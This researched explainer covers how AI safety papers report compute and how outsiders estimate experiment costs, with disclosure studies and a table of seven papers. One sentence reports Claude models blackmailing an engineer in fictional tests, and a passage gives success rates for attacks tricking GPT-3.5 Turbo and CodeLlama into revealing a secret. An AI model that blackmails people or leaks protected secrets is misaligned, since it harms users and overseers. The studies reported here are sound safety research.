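# Compute reporting in AI safety papers and how outsiders estimate what experiments cost

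## What is compute, and which numbers describe the size of an experiment?

Compute is the amount of calculation that computer chips do in an experiment. Artificial intelligence (AI) research uses a lot of it because developers make a modern AI model by passing enormous quantities of text through a program and repeatedly making slight adjustments to the program's internal numbers. Safety papers, those whose main question is how AI systems could cause harm or be made safer, vary widely in how much compute they need. Some need an afternoon of queries to another organisation's model, and others need days of work by more than a hundred specialised chips.

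The figure is useful in practice for replication, which means repeating an experiment to see whether its result holds. A reader who sees a surprising result wants to know whether a student with one graphics card could check it, or only the company that ran the experiment. *Please Report Your Compute*, an opinion article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, opens its case for disclosure by arguing that researchers who know the compute budget can work out what hardware and engineering effort a repeat would take.

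### The basic units

Most of the examples in this section come from *Deep Ignorance* (2025). In that paper, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether removing text on dangerous biology from a language model's training data would keep that knowledge out of the model, even if somebody later tried to put it back. They trained several models from scratch, some on filtered data and one on all the data, and compared them. They used Nvidia H100s, which are graphics processors (GPUs) built for data centres.

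| Term | Meaning | In one *Deep Ignorance* training run |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | The adjustable numbers inside a model; their count is the model's size | 6.9 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | The pieces of text a model processes in training, counted again at each repeat | 550 billion |
| FLOP | One floating point operation, a single addition or multiplication; the unit of total compute | 3.14 × 10²² |
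| FLOP/s | Floating point operations per second; a chip's speed | 558 trillion per chip, on average |
| Utilisation | The share of a chip's peak speed that a real run achieves | 558 trillion out of 989 trillion, or 56% |
| GPU-hour | One graphics processor used for one hour | About 15,632, from 128 chips over about five days |

Communications of the ACM puts the Perceptron, a 1958 learning machine, at 7 × 10⁵ FLOP and estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The *Deep Ignorance* run took roughly a thousandth of the GPT-4 figure.

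FLOP measures the number of floating-point operations and FLOP/s measures how many are performed per second, but papers often spell them alike. O'Brien and colleagues write "FLOPS" for both the total work of a run and the speed of a chip, so readers have to tell from context which is meant. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation "or assignment" involving floating-point numbers, which is a little wider than additions and multiplications.

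Training tokens measure how much text a model processes during training, which can exceed the amount of text in the collection because text can be repeated. Filtering left O'Brien and colleagues with less text, so they used some of it twice until the models trained on filtered text had also processed 550 billion tokens.

Utilisation is the least well-defined number in the table, because both the numerator and the denominator can be measured in different ways. The 56% figure uses Nvidia's stated peak speed for the H100 in one particular number format (chips run faster when they store numbers less precisely). O'Brien and colleagues also cite an engineering handbook that puts the highest speed achievable in practice at 794.5 trillion FLOP/s, which would make the same run's utilisation 70%. For the numerator, *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide on a personal blog, separates "model"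 utilisation, which counts only the operations the model needs, from "hardware" utilisation, which counts everything the chip executed, including redundant work. O'Brien and colleagues call their figure model utilisation, but it includes calculations that the chips did twice to save memory, so it is closer to hardware utilisation.

### Final run and development compute

All the figures in the table describe one finished training run. The final run is the one that produced the reported model or result. Development compute is all the other compute the project used, including pilots, failed runs and searches over settings.

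The final training runs can account for a small share of a project's total compute. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, recorded the compute used throughout the development of Olmo 3, a family of language models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The final runs took 1.49 million GPU-hours and development took 6.85 million, or 82% of the total. Anyone who counted only the final runs would underestimate the total by a factor of more than five. In an earlier related study, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), development took only about half of the total and included experiments to stop training from becoming unstable, trials of different starting values for the parameters, and small runs to choose the data mixture. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of stages in a modern training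 pipeline, since each stage needs its own round of trial and error.

Development's share of the hours also varies by stage. It was 68.5% for Olmo 3's pretraining, the initial training from scratch on a large body of data. It was more than 91% for each of the later stages, because the final runs there are small and the team tried many candidates. Development could easily take a similarly large share in a safety project that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further, usually on far less data). But Olmo 3 is a general-purpose model from a well-equipped laboratory, so its percentages do not automatically apply to a safety paper.

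Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, went through the logs of a single language-analysis project and found 4,789 separate computing jobs over 172 days. Training the model once was fairly cheap compared with the rest of the research.

"Training compute", though, usually means the compute used in the final run. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, describes the common measure as the FLOP needed to train the final version of a system. An article in Communications of the ACM recommends the same measure but concedes that counting earlier experiments would be more rigorous. The final-run figure is still useful for replication, because somebody who follows a complete published recipe needs roughly that much compute, plus extra for whatever goes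 wrong. To judge whether another group could have found the result in the first place, a reader needs the figure for all of development, including earlier experiments.

### Why one number is not enough

GPU-hours are easy to log and understand, but the amount of computation done in an hour depends on the chip. Morrison and colleagues used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a government supercomputer with AMD MI250X chips to generate some of Olmo 3's training data. Each MI250X contains two processors, and they counted each processor as a separate GPU. Each draws about 200 watts, while an H100 draws about 600 on comparable work. They warn that these hours are not comparable with H100 hours and leave them out of the 82% figure. Even so, the bottom line of their summary table adds the two together, and the total of about 13.2 million GPU-hours is hard to interpret because it mixes two different units.

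A FLOP count avoids that problem. The reporting form that CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, prepared for its 2026 authors calls FLOP "hardware-independent" for this reason. But a FLOP count leaves out hardware that is reserved but idle. In *Deep Ignorance*, building and running the most compute-intensive version of the data filter added 0.83% to the FLOP of one training run. The filtering pass, however, took about a day and a half on a cluster of 80 H100s. If it tied up all 80 chips throughout, that is 2,880 GPU-hours, or about 18% of a training run. The two percentages differ partly because the filter's first stage is a keyword search on ordinary processors. O'Brien and colleagues left such work out of the FLOP count because it takes so little compute, but anyone renting the cluster by the hour would still pay for the full day and a half.

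Olmo 3 shows the same effect during training. Its reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, used one group of GPUs to generate answers and another to update the model. The updating GPUs spent about 75% of their time waiting.

Computations with the same FLOP count can take different amounts of time, even on busy hardware. *FLOPs vs Real Work* (2026) repeated earlier timing experiments on convolutional layers, a standard component of image-recognition models. Configurations with equal FLOP counts had different running times, partly because chips can split some calculations into parallel pieces more easily than others. The experiments timed single layers, so they give little indication of how large the difference would be for a whole language model. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) had reported that the ranking of models can change with the measure used, such as parameters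 or speed, and concluded that "no single cost indicator is sufficient".

Money is the least stable of the common units for an experiment's size, because GPU prices change. According to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a report from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At those prices, the 15,632 GPU-hours of one *Deep Ignorance* run would cost about $27,000 or $37,000. The price also depends on the type of contract. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that transaction price and a median advertised price of $3.53, which would put the cost of the same run at about $43,000 or $55,000.

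Papers also need to state what a dollar figure covers. O'Brien and colleagues value their compute contract at $476,000, which covers all the project's pretraining runs. A reader who divides that total by the GPU-hours of a single run gets about $30 per GPU-hour, which is higher than anyone was charging for an H100.

A useful account of an experiment's size gives several numbers, and researchers disagree about which of them a paper should have to report. The numbers a reader most needs depend on what the experiment did.

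### Four kinds of safety experiment

Most safety experiments that involve a trained model do one of four things, and a single paper often does several of them. The most expensive is usually pretraining a model under altered conditions, as O'Brien and colleagues did by filtering the training data. To judge the size of such an experiment, a reader needs the number of parameters and training tokens, the type of chip, the GPU-hours and the cost of preparing the altered data. The number of runs is just as important, because the result is a comparison. Checking the effect of filtering from scratch requires training at least one model on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, which takes about 31,000 GPU-hours in total.

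Fine-tuning an existing model normally takes far less compute than pretraining one. To test whether their filtered models would regain the missing knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, or about one token for every 1,800 in pretraining. They used about 36 million tokens in a smaller run to check that the filtered models were not simply unused to multiple-choice questions. Many more groups can run experiments like these if the starting model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters.

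Token counts can be misleading when fine-tuning uses reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training material. Two versions of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model share a base that took 1.12 million GPU-hours. Turning that base into an ordinary instruction-following model took another 7,128 GPU-hours, while turning it into a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers, took 96,561. Generating text accounted for 87% of the energy used in the reasoning step. To judge the size of a fine-tuning experiment, the reader therefore needs to know the starting model and its size, the number of training tokens, the number of runs and, if the experiment uses reinforcement learning, how much text the model generated.

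A third group of researchers trains tools that read a model's internal activity. The most common is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to break that activity down into separate features, which people can often interpret. Researchers first run text through the large model, leaving the model unchanged, and record its activity at a chosen layer. Then they train the small network on the recording. *SPARC* (2025), which trains sparse autoencoders on image and text models, records the activity once and stores it, so the large models don't have to run again during training.

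*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a typical setup, using layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, and about 50 million tokens of text. The model's activity at that layer is a list of 2,304 numbers per token, so a complete recording would hold about 115 billion numbers. Storage can therefore limit an experiment as much as chips do. Training may take little compute. *SPARC* cites a comparable tool for image models that took about three days to train on one GPU.

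Autoencoders become expensive when researchers train many of them. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on every layer of two Gemma 2 models and on selected layers of a third, and they say that the cost of such a comprehensive set limits research outside industry. To judge the size of an experiment like this, a reader needs to know the model, the layers, the number of tokens of recorded activity, the size of each autoencoder and the number of autoencoders. Access to the model can matter more than any of these. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) includes an autoencoder trained on the internal activity of GPT-4. Outsiders cannot download GPT-4's parameters, so they could not repeat that part with any amount of compute.

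Researchers who evaluate a model through an API do not need their own chips. An API gives them paid remote access to a model that runs on its owner's machines. They send questions, the model produces answers (running a trained model is called inference), and the owner charges by the token. Researchers cannot see the GPU-hours or FLOP used, and often they do not know the parameter count. They can record the exact model version, the number of questions, the number of attempts per question, the tokens sent and received, and the price per token at the time.

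The cost of running a model on a test depends mostly on the length of its answers. WMDP-Bio, the biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used, has 1,273 questions. SemiAnalysis says it pays an average of about $5 per million tokens for its own AI use, much of it coding. At that price, one pass through the test would cost about $6 if each question took 1,000 tokens. Olmo 3's reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens per answer during reinforcement learning. At 10,000 tokens per question, one pass would cost about $64, and ten attempts at each question would cost nearly $640.

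## How often do machine learning papers report the compute they used?

About half of recent papers on language processing name the chips used, and perhaps a fifth of recent papers also give some indication of how much work the chips did. Both figures are rough, because every large count relied on a language model for most of the reading.

Four research groups have published such counts since October 2025. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers papers on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that researchers adapt or query. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers every available main-conference paper from three language-processing conferences. The other two groups used papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference.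 McGinness, Pagendam and Offner (2026), in *Beyond State-of-the-Art*, checked whether papers mentioned computational cost at all. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, wanted AI agents to reproduce results from 100 papers and needed to know how many GPU-hours each result would take.

| Study | Papers | What counted as disclosure | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | 6,517 on foundation models, 2022–2024 | Number of GPUs | 16.5% |
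| | | Type of GPU | 24.2% |
| | | "Inference time" | 12.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | 13,921 on language processing, 2020–2025 | Model of GPU | 49.6% |
| | | Model and number of GPUs | 38.5% |
| McGinness and colleagues | 5,285 from NeurIPS 2025 | Computational cost in any form | About 40% |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | 100 selected from NeurIPS 2025 | Compute for one chosen experiment | 20% |

### Foundation-model papers and the survey of their authors

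Hao and colleagues started with 34,828 papers accepted at eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. They narrowed these to 5,889 by searching titles and abstracts for phrases such as "large language model", then added some papers rejected by or withdrawn from one conference, ICLR. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to extract answers to a fixed list of questions from each PDF. To reduce errors, they ran the extraction ten times and took the majority answer.

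The label "inference time" is misleading. GPT-4o mini was instructed to copy out any passage that mentioned GPU time, so the 12.9% could include both a three-day training run and the two seconds a model takes to answer. Only the training time would help a reader work out how much compute the experiment used.

The percentages also include papers whose authors worked only through an API and so had no GPUs to report. These papers lower the disclosure rate even if their authors withheld nothing, so 16.5% is not the share of GPU users who reported how many they used.

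Between September and December 2024, Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 first authors about what 312 papers had left out. They recruited through university mailing lists and social media and offered a $20 gift card. Participants volunteered, and only 122 of the 312 papers were already in the main collection, so the survey is not a random sample of that collection.

For 140 papers, both the paper and the author's survey response gave the number of GPUs used. The two numbers matched for 54 papers (38.6%). The author reported more GPUs than the paper did for 65 papers (46.4%) and fewer for 21 (15.0%).

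Respondents gave two reasons for the higher numbers. Some of the extra GPUs had probably been used for experiments left out of the paper. Authors had also often used several clusters of different sizes but described only the one that supported the largest set of experiments. Neither practice is necessarily dishonest, because a methods section normally describes the experiments in the paper, and authors usually leave out the rest, which is development compute.

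Hao and colleagues don't explain the 21 papers with lower numbers. Respondents may have misremembered, since the survey asked about projects that might have finished long before. The comparison also covers only the number of GPUs, not how long they ran. An author who used 16 GPUs for one day but reported eight for two days would appear to have understated the hardware, although the GPU-hours are the same. The 46.4% is therefore good evidence that papers describe hardware incompletely, but weaker evidence of how much compute they leave out.

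### Which of the survey's figures can be trusted?

Several numbers in the study conflict. The two totals, 5,889 and 6,517, are the easiest to reconcile. The smaller counts only accepted papers, while the larger adds 751 rejected or withdrawn ICLR papers and subtracts 123 duplicates. The main text gives 613 rejected or withdrawn papers, which matches neither the 751 nor the 628 that remain after the subtraction. Hao and colleagues still give both totals on the project's website, *Chasing Compute*. The rate for GPU type is less certain because one paragraph gives it as both 16.8% and 24.2%.

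There is a more serious conflict in the figures for the check on GPT-4o mini. Two researchers went through the 312 survey papers themselves, and the text states that they found GPU numbers in 172 papers, GPU types in 141 and GPU-hours in 249. But it gives "missing" rates of 59.7%, 48.3% and 88.6%. If 249 of the 312 papers contained GPU-hours, the missing rate would be about 20%, not 88.6%.

Dividing the counts by the number of authors who answered each question suggests what went wrong:

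| Item | Authors who answered | Papers said to contain it | Second column ÷ first | Stated missing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | 288 | 172 | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| Type of GPU | 292 | 141 | 48.3% | 48.3% |
| GPU-hours | 281 | 249 | 88.6% | 88.6% |

Three exact matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so 172, 141 and 249 are almost certainly the numbers of papers that lacked each item. That leaves 116 papers that reported the number of GPUs, 151 that reported the type and only 32 that reported GPU-hours. GPT-4o mini also reportedly found a GPU count in 116 papers.

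The same correction may explain the 140 papers in the comparison, since 312 minus 172 is 140. But that subtraction would still include the 24 papers that used other hardware, such as ordinary processors. If those 24 were in the comparison and none was among the 65, removing them would raise the share of authors who had used more GPUs than they reported from 46% to 56%. Hao and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at 140, so this is only a guess.

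If this correction is right and the researchers' counts are actually counts of missing items, the study has no separate human figure to compare with GPT-4o mini's, so readers cannot tell how many disclosures the model overlooked. If the text is instead taken literally, the model overlooked a third of the GPU numbers and almost nine-tenths of the GPU-hours.

Chen and colleagues provide an outside check. They tested GPT-4o mini on hand-labelled passages from 400 papers. The model found 84% of the GPU names, or 80% when it also had to get the number of GPUs right. About 9% of the names it returned were wrong. With errors of that size, the true reporting rate would be about 26% instead of 24% for GPU type, and about 18% instead of 16.5% for the number of GPUs. This suggests that most of the missing information is absent from the papers themselves.

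Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a harder task, though. It had to process entire PDFs without their images and choose the GPU type from a short list with no "other" option. Chen and colleagues also found a rate twice as high in a collection that covers some of the same conferences and years. Part of that difference probably comes from foundation-model papers that rely on APIs, and part may come from disclosures that GPT-4o mini missed. The published data do not separate the two, so it is safest to treat the Hao percentages as lower bounds.

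### Language-processing papers since 2020

The study by Chen and colleagues is better tested. It covers papers from ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, three language-processing conferences. They removed each paper's introduction and related-work section, where authors often mention other people's hardware. They then cut the remaining text into short overlapping pieces and used the model DeepSeek-V3.2 to search for GPUs that the authors had used themselves.

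They compared its answers with the 400 hand-labelled papers. It scored 0.93 out of 1 for the model of GPU and 0.88 when the count also had to match, on a measure that penalises both missed and invented GPUs. Two people labelled 120 of the papers independently and agreed on the GPU model in 91% of cases, so the machine's errors are not much larger than the disagreements between people. The test papers were mainly EMNLP 2025 papers whose authors had declared that they reported compute, so the score may be lower for older papers or vaguer descriptions.

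The share of papers that named a GPU model rose from roughly 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2025, and the share that gave both the model and the number of GPUs rose from about 15% to 49%. Rates also differ by conference, with 31% of papers at NAACL and 55% at EMNLP naming the GPU model.

Company secrecy does not seem to explain the gaps in this collection. After adjusting for year, conference and topic, Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in disclosure between papers with and without industry participation. They estimated that the disclosure rate was 0.9 percentage points lower with industry participation, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 points lower to 2.7 points higher.

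Earlier checks found much worse reporting, but they used stricter tests. In *Show Your Work* (2019), Jesse Dodge and colleagues drew up a checklist of experimental details and applied it to 50 randomly chosen EMNLP 2018 papers that reported experiments. None met every item. A paper could fail by omitting a single detail, so the result doesn't show how many papers reported their compute.

The opinion article in Communications of the ACM examined the papers that won awards or honourable mentions at ICLR, AAAI and NeurIPS in 2021, and it too found none that stated training compute in unambiguous terms, such as a FLOP count. It explicitly did not accept hardware plus training time as a substitute. A paper that reported "eight V100s for three days" would therefore have failed, although a reader could make a reasonable estimate from it. Prizewinning papers are also a small and unusual group.

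These two zeros and the later 57% cannot be treated as a trend. Only Chen and colleagues measured reporting consistently over time, and they measured how often papers name their hardware.

### Why naming the hardware does not reveal the compute

A GPU model and a count give the speed of the equipment. To get from there to an amount of calculation, a reader also needs the running time and the utilisation:

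total compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × running time

Compute estimates depend heavily on how long the hardware ran. The *Deep Ignorance* training run used 128 H100s, which together did about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP a day. If O'Brien and colleagues had reported only the number and type of GPUs, readers could not have distinguished a one-hour test of 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP from a month of training that used 720 times as much compute, or 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

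Chen and colleagues multiply the number of GPUs by peak speed and call the result "reported hardware capability", which they distinguish from consumption. If a paper lists several set-ups, they take the largest, since adding them together could count the same machines twice. If a paper names a GPU model without a number, they assume one GPU as a minimum. They told the model that extracted the data to ignore running time, so the measure doesn't reflect how long anything ran.

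They therefore checked whether the papers contained enough information to measure consumption. They took 240 papers that reported GPU use, 15 from each conference in each year. They manually searched the passages about GPUs for anything that might bear on consumption, such as how long a run took, how many runs there were or how many tokens the model processed. They found such information in 92 papers (38.3%) and none in the other 148.

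Even the 92 papers did not give enough detail for a common measure. One might give the hours for a single run, and another the number of runs but not their length. Chen and colleagues concluded that they could not convert such details into GPU-hours without extra assumptions, and they gave up on measuring compute use across the collection.

If about half of all papers report a GPU model, and 38.3% of those contain such a clue, then roughly 19% of the whole collection does both. This is the source of the "perhaps a fifth" above, and it could be too high or too low. The reviewers saw only the passages the model extracted, so they would have missed a training time stated elsewhere in a paper. But a clue such as a token count is far from a full account of the compute used. The sample also gave every conference and year equal weight, although some had many more papers than others.

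Researchers who rely on APIs have no GPUs of their own to report. Chen and colleagues treat the compute behind API-based papers as unknown, not zero, but their measure cannot capture it. As more researchers use APIs, GPU disclosures will cover a shrinking share of the compute behind published results.

### Two counts from NeurIPS 2025

The 40% that McGinness and colleagues found at NeurIPS 2025 is higher than the Hao figures, but they asked a language model whether each paper "reports the computational cost of its methods" without defining cost. A total in GPU-hours would qualify. Presumably, a table showing that a new method runs twice as fast as an old one would also qualify, though it need not reveal anything about the size of the project.

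The researchers chose the model for this job by testing eight models on the same 200 papers. The five strongest agreed with one another at least 90% of the time, and the researchers picked the smallest of those, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. This agreement suggests the models are consistent, but models can share a mistake, and the study didn't compare their answers with those of human readers. The agreement figure also combines all the questions, including easy ones such as whether a paper used a language model, so agreement on the vaguer question about cost may have been lower.

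The same review found that only about 1% of papers mentioned carbon emissions or any other environmental effect. Energy estimates usually start from the hardware and its running time, so many researchers who reported some of their compute use may have had enough information to estimate emissions roughly but not done so.

Salunkhe and colleagues tested compute reporting more practically, because they had to assign each paper a GPU budget. For each one, they chose the experiment that would establish the main claim with the least compute and estimated how many H100-hours it would need. They could take only 20 of the 100 estimates directly from the papers, and based the rest on the experiment's configuration or other information.

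One example from Salunkhe and colleagues shows how little a direct estimate may require. A table in a paper on adapting an image-and-text model lists 12.7 minutes as the time the method took to reach its result. They multiplied this by 0.32 to convert from an A100 to the faster H100 and got 0.07 H100-hours. In their notes, they classify the figure as reported by the paper, but they cite the accompanying code repository for the type of GPU, so someone with only the PDF might not have been able to make the estimate.

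The 20% describes the papers in the benchmark, which are not representative of NeurIPS as a whole. The researchers excluded experiments above 96 H100-hours and papers that needed a paid API. Papers without released code made up a third of the benchmark but only 13% of the papers the researchers had classified, and authors who share less code may also share fewer details about compute. The researchers also needed a figure for one small experiment, so a paper that gave only the total for the project would not have been enough. Still, this is the only one of the four counts in which somebody needed the number for a practical purpose, and in four cases out of five the paper did not give it.

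### Disclosure by model developers

Researchers who build on someone else's model depend on its developer for some of the information about compute, and developers disclose even less than researchers do in papers. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) found that on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, only 2,422 of more than two million repositories had an entry for carbon emissions. Less than 0.2% of models came with any environmental information.

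Disclosure is slightly better for popular models. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) examines the 20 models used most in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. The developer had published environmental data for one of them. For three more, the developer had released the parameters and details such as GPU type and training time, so outsiders could make an estimate.

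*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 14 AI companies. Nine named their compute provider, but only IBM and Writer disclosed both the compute for their final training run and the total including research and development. The developers of the models that outsiders believe took the most compute revealed the least about it.

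## What do AI safety papers disclose about their compute?

Compute disclosures in AI safety papers range from a single line naming two graphics cards to itemised tables of GPU-hours. Nobody seems to have measured how common either is among safety papers alone.

The closest evidence on this question comes from a small pilot study at Lancaster University. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) checked ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, for five signs of good research practice, none of which concerns compute. One of the ten papers met the standard for transparency and disclosure, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Navaie coded all ten papers alone, and the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval for the share meeting the transparency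 standard runs from about 2% to 40%. A fuller study of at least 30 papers, with a second coder, is in progress.

Navaie also scored eight influential alignment papers against a proposed code of practice. Under one of its principles, authors should disclose advantages that an independent replicator would not share, which Navaie takes to include proprietary compute. All eight papers scored zero on that principle, but it also covers funding, failed experiments and the correction of errors, so the zeros are weak evidence about compute disclosure.

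Readers need to know which model the researchers used before they can estimate an experiment's compute. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025), a larger review from a neighbouring field, covered all 72 papers built around large language models at leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. About half of these papers studied the security or safety of the models themselves. Fifty-three of the 72 (73.6%) gave too little detail to identify the exact model, and in nine more the problem affected part of the study. None of the papers discussed the problem.

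Details missing from a paper can affect its results. Evertz and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to trick each of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo into revealing a secret. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on one version and 16.1% on the other, although a paper might call both "GPT-3.5 Turbo". With open-weight models, authors often leave out the number format used to store the parameters, which affects what hardware is needed and may also affect the result. Less precise formats shrink a model so that it can run on smaller and cheaper chips. One copy of CodeLlama, a programming model with 7 billion parameters, revealed the secret in 18% of attempts at full precision and 70% in its most compressed form.

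### What follows from the general counts

Safety papers go through the same conferences as other machine-learning papers, so disclosure rates for the whole field are a reasonable first guess. Perhaps half of papers name the chips used, and far fewer give the amount of computation.

That guess could still be badly wrong. Safety papers made up about 6% of the papers accepted in 2025 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three large machine-learning conferences. If NeurIPS had the same share, the 5,285 papers that McGinness and colleagues counted included about 320 on safety, too few to have much effect on the overall rate. Even if only 10% of the safety papers mentioned computational cost, the overall rate would still be 40% if 42% of the other papers mentioned it.

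Even the direction of the difference is hard to predict. One analysis of 521 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025 sorted 330 of them by the kind of model they used. About 74% of those used at least one closed model, usually together with open-weight ones. Using closed models would lower the disclosure rate, since authors who work through an API have no GPUs to report. But many safety experiments fine-tune or examine a small model on a handful of GPUs, which authors can describe in one sentence.

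Anyone with the paper-by-paper labels behind the McGinness count might get a first figure quickly by matching them to a list of safety papers. That figure would share the count's vague definition of cost, but it would at least be specific to safety papers.

### How a count could be made

A public tally from 2026 lists AI safety papers that could be sampled to study compute reporting. It used a language model to classify every paper accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025, based on titles and abstracts. Of the 55,794 papers, 2,328 (4.2%) were classified as AI safety. The list links to the papers, and 1,743 of the 2,328 AI safety papers date from 2025 or 2026, so a random sample would mostly show current practice.

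Nobody would need to read all 2,328. For a random sample of *n* papers in which a share *p* discloses some item, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If half the papers disclosed a given item, a sample of 100 would give an estimate of that share accurate to within about ten percentage points, and a sample of 400 to within about five. At 20 minutes per paper, two people each reading all 400 would need about 270 hours in total.

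A random sample would barely cover some kinds of research, though. Interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and alignment training account for 48% of the list. Only nine papers are about control, which means preventing harm from a model that might be working against its users, and a sample of 400 would probably include one or two of them. Only five are about models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, and the sample would include perhaps one. The researchers should read all the papers in these small groups and weight them accordingly.

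Readers should first record what kind of compute each experiment used: owned or rented chips, an API, both, or neither. Otherwise, a theoretical paper that needed no compute would be counted as failing to disclose it. They could then look for the number of parameters and training tokens, the type and number of chips, the running time, the API usage and the money spent. For each figure, they should note whether it covers one run or the whole project and where it appears, since an appendix or a code repository sometimes contains what the main text leaves out.

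The most useful question for the form is whether a reader could work out the total GPU-hours without guessing. With a looser question, the details collected would again be too varied to add up, as Chen and colleagues found.

Evertz and colleagues offer a good method for reading the papers. Two reviewers assessed each paper independently and then discussed their disagreements, and a larger group settled the hard cases. A team with a few hundred papers labelled this way could test a language model on them and, if it did well enough, use it to label the rest.

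The list is an imperfect source because the classifier used only titles and abstracts, and had separate categories for fairness, truthfulness and explainability, all of which some people would call safety. The definition matters a great deal. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks research output, made a much broader count and found 11,829 English-language AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author at an American organisation. It put these at 21% of the world total, which implies roughly 56,000 articles worldwide, compared with 585 in the conference tally for the same years. The Observatory's count is larger partly because it covers many more places of publication, but a disclosure rate for one of these collections might still be a poor guide to the other.

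A bigger problem is that much safety research never goes to a conference. Anthropic's website lists 51 alignment posts, 35 interpretability posts and 38 posts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests what its models can do. The tally includes 51 conference papers with an Anthropic author, 74 with one from OpenAI and 107 with one from Google DeepMind, so the three companies contributed to at most about 10% of the papers on the list. The set of 521 papers and posts came from annual reviews of the field and included work published outside conferences. In that set, frontier AI companies contributed to 36% of the items with a known affiliation.

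The conference list therefore under-represents the organisations with the most compute. Its papers also all went through conference review, where a form may have asked about compute, whereas a company can publish a post on its website without filling in such a form. I expect a count limited to conferences to make the field look more open than it is, so these posts need a separate sample and percentage.

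### Seven safety papers compared

Until somebody does the count, the seven papers below can only illustrate what disclosure looks like. Six of them have a section or a checklist answer about compute, so they probably make the field's disclosure look better than it is.

*Deep Ignorance*, the study of filtered training data, is the largest experiment of the seven. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a research post from Anthropic, is the only one with no section on compute. It reports on different ways of training Claude models to stop behaviour such as blackmailing an engineer in fictional tests.

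Two of the others study how to examine a model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) measures how an audit's accuracy depends on the auditor's resources, including when the audit measures unequal treatment between groups. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines methods that turn a model's internal activity into ordinary text.

The last three include answers to the checklist that NeurIPS asks authors to complete. *LPS-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents that operate a computer notice dangers while planning long tasks. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trains reasoning models on safety examples that the models generate themselves, and *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) steers a model towards safe outputs without any training.

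A dash in the table means that the item is missing from the paper's description of its compute, though it may appear elsewhere in the paper. For the Anthropic post, a dash means that the item is missing from the description of the methods.

| Paper | Model size | Training tokens | Hardware | GPU-hours | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | 550 billion per run | 128 H100s | About 15,632 per run | $476,000 for all pretraining |
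| Kutasov and colleagues | Models named, no sizes | 3 million to 350 million, depending on the experiment | — | — | — |
| *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* | — | — | Listed for each model audited | 458.2 for the main fitting stage, 10.8 for another stage | — |
| *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* | Models named | — | A100s and GH200s | Itemised by experiment, as a lower bound | — |
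| *LPS-Bench* | — | — | Four A40s | About 672 | About 5,000 yuan on APIs |
| *ThinkSafe* | — | — | Two H100s | Running times only | — |
| *Decoupled Safety Control* | — | None, as it involves no training | GPU type and memory | Running times only | — |

O'Brien and colleagues give the fullest account. They break down the compute for their data filter into five jobs, and about half of it was used to generate artificial training text with a 70-billion-parameter model. They also explain how their compute budget shaped the research. They trained their models only until the models reached 50% on a public biology test, then used the remaining compute for filtering experiments, which helps explain why the models are weak for their size. They left one obvious rival safeguard out of the comparison partly because it takes so much compute.

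The audit paper covers a much smaller experiment in similar detail. Its main stage fitted small predictive models at an average of 0.384 minutes (about 23 seconds) each. A reader can divide the total of 458.2 GPU-hours by this average to get about 71,600 fits. Someone with less compute can also use the average to plan a smaller version, since 1,000 fits would take about 6.4 GPU-hours.

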